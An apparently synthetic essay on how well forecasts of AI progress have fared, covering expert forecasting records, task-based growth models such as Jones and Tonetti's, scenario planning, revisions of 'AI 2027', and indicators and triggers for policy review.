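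The forecast for 2027 is harder to score. Some panel members gave low probabilities because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. The institute has also said that a computer check of the Riemann proof is not enough, and that mathematicians must first understand and broadly accept the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). The 10% forecast would score 0.01 if the question required an award, because the answer for 2027 would be no, but 0.81 if it required only a solution.

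Other forecasts of AI capability and use were also too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compared several of these forecasts with what happened. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Median expert in 2025: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
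| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Average in 2025: below 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Median expert in spring 2026: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of American work done with AI | Most of the panel in 2025: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

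AI researchers outside the panel made an even larger error about mathematics. According to Todd, more than 1,000 of them answered a survey in December 2024, and their median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd himself gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

The table somewhat exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated AI. A forecast of 75% by 2030 can prove too low in 2026, but nobody can show it was too high until 2030. The first long-range forecasts to be settled are therefore mostly those that were too cautious. The forecast of AI use for the end of 2025 doesn't have this problem, and it was also too low, though only by 1.7 percentage points.

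Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This was an easier forecast, because someone who knew nothing about AI could have made it by assuming that the economy would carry on as usual.

### The record on social change

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who also works on LEAP, collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts over two decades for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked about political and economic events, such as whether a government would fall or a country's growth would speed up. On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave every possible outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends.

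Tetlock and three co-authors later examined forecasts up to 25 years ahead in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that their borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than other experts on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on borders, where specialists had no advantage to begin with, so a good short-term record may help show which long-term forecasts deserve attention.

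Both kinds of event are rare, so a simple base rate is hard to beat. If 2% of countries change their borders in a given period, a forecaster who answers 2% for every country has an average Brier score of about 0.02. That score looks excellent, even though the forecasts don't distinguish the countries that will change from those that won't.

The closest test to forecasting AI's social effects is *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), by the psychologist Igor Grossmann and many co-authors. They gave teams of social scientists past data on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the United States, and asked for monthly forecasts for the year from May 2020. In the first round, 86 teams made 359 forecasts. Six months later, 120 teams made or updated 546. Grossmann and colleagues compared them with three simple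 models:

- the average of past values;
- a *random walk*, which in its simplest form predicts that the next value will equal the last one;
- a straight line through past values.

On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than these simple models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had studied the subject, included people from several disciplines, based their forecasts on past data and kept their own models simple. The pandemic made this an unusual year, but the simple models were used to forecast the same year.

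Forecasts of technology have a better record in computing than in most other fields. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel of experts judge the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). Fewer than half of the predictions had come true in time, but about 80% of those on computers and communications had. Forecasters of computing could extend long-running trends in cost and performance.

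In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Shannon Fye and three co-authors looked at how forecasters had reached their predictions. Quantitative methods best predicted when something would happen, while experts' predictions were the most likely to come true eventually. Forecasts were also more accurate over shorter periods. Predicted dates were too early about as often as they were too late, whereas the recent forecasts of AI capability mostly gave dates that were too late.

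Forecasts for the near future can be well *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The platforms' combined forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they had systematic errors on some of the most consequential subjects. Experts also tend to miss unexpected events. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 outlooks for the coming year and found that only 16% named the event that later moved markets.

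Economists have good reason to start from past growth, because simple trends have been hard to beat in forecasts of society. But the same caution led experts to greatly underestimate progress in AI and mathematics. Which record is the better guide to growth depends on how closely the economy follows AI capability. So far it has not followed closely, but the period is short, and the growth trend's accuracy to date does not show that it will continue.

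AI systems may soon make many of these forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question in a summer 2026 contest, a difference that could easily be chance. A year earlier the professionals had won by about 20 points. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but he lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. Economists need conditional forecasts most when they want to know what a tax, a training scheme or a faster model would change.

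## Economic models and written scenarios

A growth model is a conditional forecast in equations. An economist assumes how fast AI takes over work and uses the model to calculate the effect on output. A written scenario does something similar in prose, and can include laws, rivalries and mistakes that are hard to express as numbers.

### How bottleneck tasks limit growth

*Task-based* models treat production as many tasks that people or machines can do. The effect of improving some tasks depends on how easily those tasks can replace the others, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is zero, producers need every task in fixed proportions, as a bicycle maker needs two wheels for each frame. Whenever σ is below 1, even an unlimited supply of some tasks can't make up for a shortage of the rest.

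Suppose AI makes some tasks free, and those tasks account for a share *s* of today's costs. If the people who did them all move to the remaining tasks, output can rise at most by a factor of

(1 − *s*)^(−1/(1 − σ))

The limit is 2 when *s* is 0.5 and σ is 0, because twice as many people can now work on the remaining tasks. The limit is 4 when σ is 0.5. If the displaced people stayed idle, the limits would be 1 and 2, so finding them new work doubles output in both cases.

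| Share of today's costs that becomes free | Limit if σ = 0 | Limit if σ = 0.3 | Limit if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |

Most of the possible gain comes from the last few tasks. If AI took over tasks worth one percentage point of today's costs every year, and σ were 0.3, this would add about 1.5% a year to output over the first decade, but about 44% a year as AI's share of the tasks rose from 90% to 99%. Change could therefore be gradual for most of a century and then extremely fast, even with automation at a constant pace, so a long period of modest growth would not show that growth will stay modest.

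Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set σ at 0.3. Part of their evidence is the share of American business income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other tasks, businesses would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper. But computers have so far been able to do only a limited range of tasks, and the share could rise again if AI takes over many new ones.

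### Why growth models disagree

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) contains the best-known low estimate. He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, and that this would cut the cost of each by about 14.4%. The gain in total factor productivity over the whole decade is then

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66%

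or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his figures and arrived at about 0.7 points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti. Acemoglu took his inputs from studies of early language models, so his result depends on AI's range of tasks and cost savings staying close to what those studies found. AI agents that finish a day's programming on their own were not among the systems studied.

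In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation spreads to more tasks over time. A firm automates a task when the machine costs the same as the worker, so it gains nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate depends on an unusual source, ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which they used to find out which tasks businesses had automated and when.

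They then use the model to project growth under two assumptions. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so that date only marks where the equations stop being useful. In both cases automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, but growth can't explode until machines can do the last human tasks.

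The results are sensitive to the details. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes an earlier draft in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even the fast case, with growth of 13% a year by 2040, is too slow. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

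AI could be dangerous even while economic growth is slow. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that bottlenecks delay the benefits of AI, but some of the risks may come sooner. Nearly all of an economy's tasks must improve before it can grow much faster, but a criminal may need only one very capable tool to attack the financial system.

Tom Davidson's takeoff model forecasts AI progress rather than national income. In the 2023 version, he gave even odds that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in less than three years. The model tracked spending on computing power, the price of chips and the efficiency of algorithms. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who later judged that Davidson's estimates were close for spending and chip prices but far too low for algorithms, which improved by about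 200% a year instead of the estimated 30%.

A newer version, which Davidson published with Tom Houlden in 2025, turns on a number called *r*. If researchers double all the effort that has ever gone into AI software, *r* is the number of times the software's efficiency doubles. Once AI does the research, better software also means more research. In a simple case with a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes

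2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.2, their central estimate, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.4, the bottom of their range, each takes 2.8 times as long and progress fades. Davidson and Houlden concluded that there was about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one. The result would be weaker if experiments need more chips, which is a bottleneck of the same kind as in the growth models.

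GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, connects AI progress to the whole economy. Investors buy computing power, computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. In the basic version of the model, investors foresee the returns and invest accordingly, so growth can become many times faster than today's before AI can do every task. Epoch AI put the model online so that users could change its assumptions.

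| Model | Result | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.1 points a year of extra productivity growth for a decade | AI stays close to the tasks and savings found in early studies |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 | Automation continues its historical pattern |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Infinite income around 2060 | Every industry automates as fast as computer makers have |
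| Davidson and Houlden | Probably more than three years of AI progress within one | Better software speeds up research faster than new ideas become harder to find |
| GATE | Growth many times faster than today's | Enough computing power can automate nearly every task, and investors pay for it |

The models' results differ mostly because they assume different speeds and extents of automation. Growth can be explosive despite bottlenecks, as in Jones and Tonetti's fast case, but even very rapid AI progress may not produce it if people still have to do half of the work. The models are therefore more useful for working out what follows from an assumption about automation than for deciding which assumption is right. They also leave out most of the reasons a hospital or a court might keep a task for people after a machine could do it.

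### Building a set of scenarios

Planners use scenarios when they can't agree on probabilities, or when the important causes are political. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell made the method famous in the 1970s. It usually has seven steps:

1. *Set the question.* A health ministry might ask how many radiologists to train for 2035.
2. *List the driving forces*, such as the accuracy of scan-reading software, the law, the number of scans and doctors' pay.
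3. *Choose the critical uncertainties.* These are forces that would change the answer and could plausibly go either way. An ageing population matters a great deal, but the ministry can already predict it fairly well.
4. *Branch.* Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four combinations, and the planners drop any that make no sense or lead to the same decision.
5. *Write a short history of each branch*, explaining how the country got there. This often reveals that a combination needs an unlikely event.
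6. *Choose indicators*, meaning observations that would show which branch is coming true.
7. *Test plans in every branch*, including the ones nobody likes.

In the last step, the ministry could estimate the *regret* of each plan, which is how much worse it turns out than the best plan for that branch. The figures here are invented, in millions of dollars:

| Plan | Software may report alone | Software could, but a doctor must sign | Software still needs help |
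|---|---|---|---|
| Train as many as now | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Train half as many | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| Train slightly fewer, with broader skills | 15 | 10 | 20 |

The third plan's largest regret is 20, compared with 40 and 80 for the others, although it is not the best plan in any branch. A ministry that has no idea which branch is likely might well choose it. If the ministry were 95% sure that software would report alone, halving the intake would have the lowest expected regret, so good probabilities, when they exist, can change the choice.

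*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June by the UK Government Office for Science, has five scenarios, called Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and separate annexes on AI capability and critical uncertainties. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) has four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD's main scenarios differ in the pace of AI progress, so a labour ministry would still have to add its own assumptions about adoption and law.

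Scenario writers who borrow driving forces from other scenarios may also copy their blind spots. CFG, a European think tank, was influenced early on by another AI scenario when it decided to track the supply of computing power and competition between organisations in all its scenarios. Sharing parameters makes scenarios easier to compare, but if they all leave out the same force, reading more of them won't reveal the omission.

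### "AI 2027" and its revisions

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, follows one course of events almost month by month. A fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The story branches only near the end. In one ending, the race with China continues and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, a slowdown lets a small group of people keep control.

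In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people a specific hypothesis to examine. The scenario's detail has also made its errors measurable. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%.

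Their dates have moved both later and earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median date for an *automated coder* earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough at writing software that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it.

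In August the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, added a method based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

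which gives May 2028. If uplift were only 1.04 today, roughly his lower bound, the wait would be 44 months. If it doubled every three and a half months, the wait would be 15. Some of the evidence for these inputs comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

The newest revision came on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. At this milestone a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They changed their minds mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Progress at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI, implies a speed-up from AI of roughly

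1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

which would put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Across that range, the same sum gives anything from about 1.1 to 2.5. Lifland and colleagues wrote their update quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors, though they doubted that these would change the conclusion. A forecast that depends so heavily on one estimate could easily move again.

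### How "What 2026 looks like" turned out

Kokotajlo has a longer record to judge, since the five years he forecast in August 2021 are almost over. In *What 2026 looks like*, written more than a year before ChatGPT's release, he imagined 2022 and then each year through 2026, each time assuming that the earlier years had gone as he described.

| Type | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | By 2025, developers get better answers by running models for longer, in "bureaucracies" of cooperating AI processes | Right: reasoning models and teams of agents work this way |
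| Technical | In 2026, AI assistants finally do serious economic work | Right |
| Technical | AI matches human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, and training on games leads to useful agents | Diplomacy came in 2022, and agents came from training on mathematics, coding and web research |
| Industrial | New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024, but another shortage follows by 2026 | Wrong about 2024, when most new factories were late; right about 2026 |
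| Social | Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | Right direction, but too low: more than a billion people use AI |
| Social | AI has not yet sped up world economic growth | Right so far |
| Social | AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into four political territories | Wrong |

The technical predictions were better, as Narayanan and Kapoor also found, but still too cautious about what the best systems could do. In the essay, AI in 2025 still has hardly any useful research ideas, and no AI system in 2026 does anything like helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

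An earlier assessment, *evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025), reached a similar verdict. It graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, and its yearly scores total 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. Its author thought specific technical claims had done better than claims about society. However, he spent only about an hour on the grading and had to turn loose remarks such as "the hype is building" into predictions.

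Kokotajlo had already conceded that his social predictions were less accurate, but he gave a more mixed account in a 2026 interview. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) reports that he thinks he "basically missed" on propaganda, although he remains unsure how much covert influence AI has had. He denied overestimating the spread of AI, since chatbots have more users than he expected.

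Kokotajlo was roughly right about how many people would use AI and about its small effect on growth, but wrong about how companies and political groups would behave. He expected technology companies to keep steering political discussion through moderation, and their opponents to build a separate internet. Instead, many companies moderated less, and Elon Musk bought Twitter. Nobody could have predicted these changes from the abilities of a language model. *AI 2027* has a similar weakness so far. Its August self-assessment listed public attention to AI as the scenario's biggest numerical error, and reported no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects, which the scenario places in mid-2026.

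This record justifies taking Kokotajlo's technical forecasts seriously. It gives much less support to the parts of *AI 2027* about governments, and one successful essay can't show how often his forecasts would be right.

### Why a vivid story seems likely

Adding detail to a story can only make it less probable, but people often find the detailed version more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was higher, at 0.47% compared with 0.14%, because the invasion gave people a reason to imagine the suspension. But relations could also be suspended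 without an invasion, so the first group's estimate should have been at least as high.

A scenario with ten steps has the same problem on a larger scale. If each step has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole sequence is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

A sensible person would expect each of the ten steps, but the story as a whole will probably not happen. On average, two of the steps would go differently, so a history without surprises would be unusual. Kokotajlo agrees that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims.

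Superintelligence in 2027 could be far more likely than the particular events of *AI 2027*, because many different paths may lead to it. Writing out the steps can show forecasters that they rejected an outcome too quickly, or reveal a missing step that nobody can supply. One way to counter the persuasive effect of vivid detail is to write an equally detailed story with a different ending, then identify the steps where the two differ.

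### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasts of AI, unlike weather forecasts, can affect what they predict. Sarma and colleagues use Moore's law as an example. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. The industry made the trend a baseline for its planning, and companies invested to keep up with it because they expected their rivals to. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of early AGI can be self-fulfilling in the same way, by attracting money and researchers.

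Policy can have the opposite effect. Suppose a disaster would have a 40% chance if nobody expected it, and that each percentage point in a published forecast leads governments to take precautions that remove 0.3 points. If *p* is the published forecast, the actual chance is

0.4 − 0.3*p*

A forecaster who publishes 40% lowers the chance to 28% and will seem to have exaggerated. Only a forecast of about 31% remains correct after publication. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecaster can in principle allow for such reactions. In practice, nobody knows how strongly governments will react to a forecast about AI.

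Kokotajlo and his colleagues are trying to cause a reaction. The AI Futures Project published proposals for regulating advanced AI in the summer of 2026, and Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Since August the group has also made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as technically possible. This separates the forecast from its political effects, but makes it harder to test. If superhuman researchers don't appear in 2027, readers will have to decide whether the forecast was wrong or governments and companies slowed development enough that its condition wasn't met.

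### Indicators and triggers

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for events that are plausible and serious without first agreeing on their probability. The RAND researchers recommend tracking five areas, each of which bears on a different disagreement:

| What to track | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| Results on reasoning tests that memorisation can't solve | Whether current methods are enough |
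| The share of AI research that AI does | Whether AI progress will feed on itself |
| Productivity figures, and use beyond pilot projects | How long capability takes to affect the economy |
| The cost of training, and whether larger models keep improving | Whether larger investments bring smaller returns |
| Performance on hacking, biology and other security tests | Whether knowledge has become practical ability |

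An indicator is useful only if its probability differs between scenarios. Suppose planners give a fast scenario a 20% chance, and some event is 60% likely in that scenario but 15% likely otherwise. If the event happens, the odds of the fast scenario rise by a factor of 0.6/0.15, or 4, and its probability rises from 20% to 50%. Growth in the number of chatbot users would hardly change the odds, because almost every scenario includes it.

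A *trigger* is a result that planners choose in advance as a reason to reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise their slower scenarios if AI completes multi-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. It may not be obvious when a trigger has been met. Claude's rewrite of Bun took 11 days and would have taken people far longer, but an engineer supervised it, so planners could disagree about whether it came close to the first trigger.

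For this reason, the RAND researchers warn against triggers that start a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to last for years, but policy did not change dramatically after any of these results. In early 2026, the researchers' own table also listed FrontierMath as a test on which AI was still well below experts, but by September the best score was 94%. A trigger should therefore start a review by people who can judge what the result means.

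Some preparation has to come before any trigger. Security agencies need access to a model before its release to test it for dangerous capabilities. Support for displaced workers can wait for signs of job losses, but a government may need years to pass the laws, find the money and set up retraining programmes, so it has to start that work earlier.
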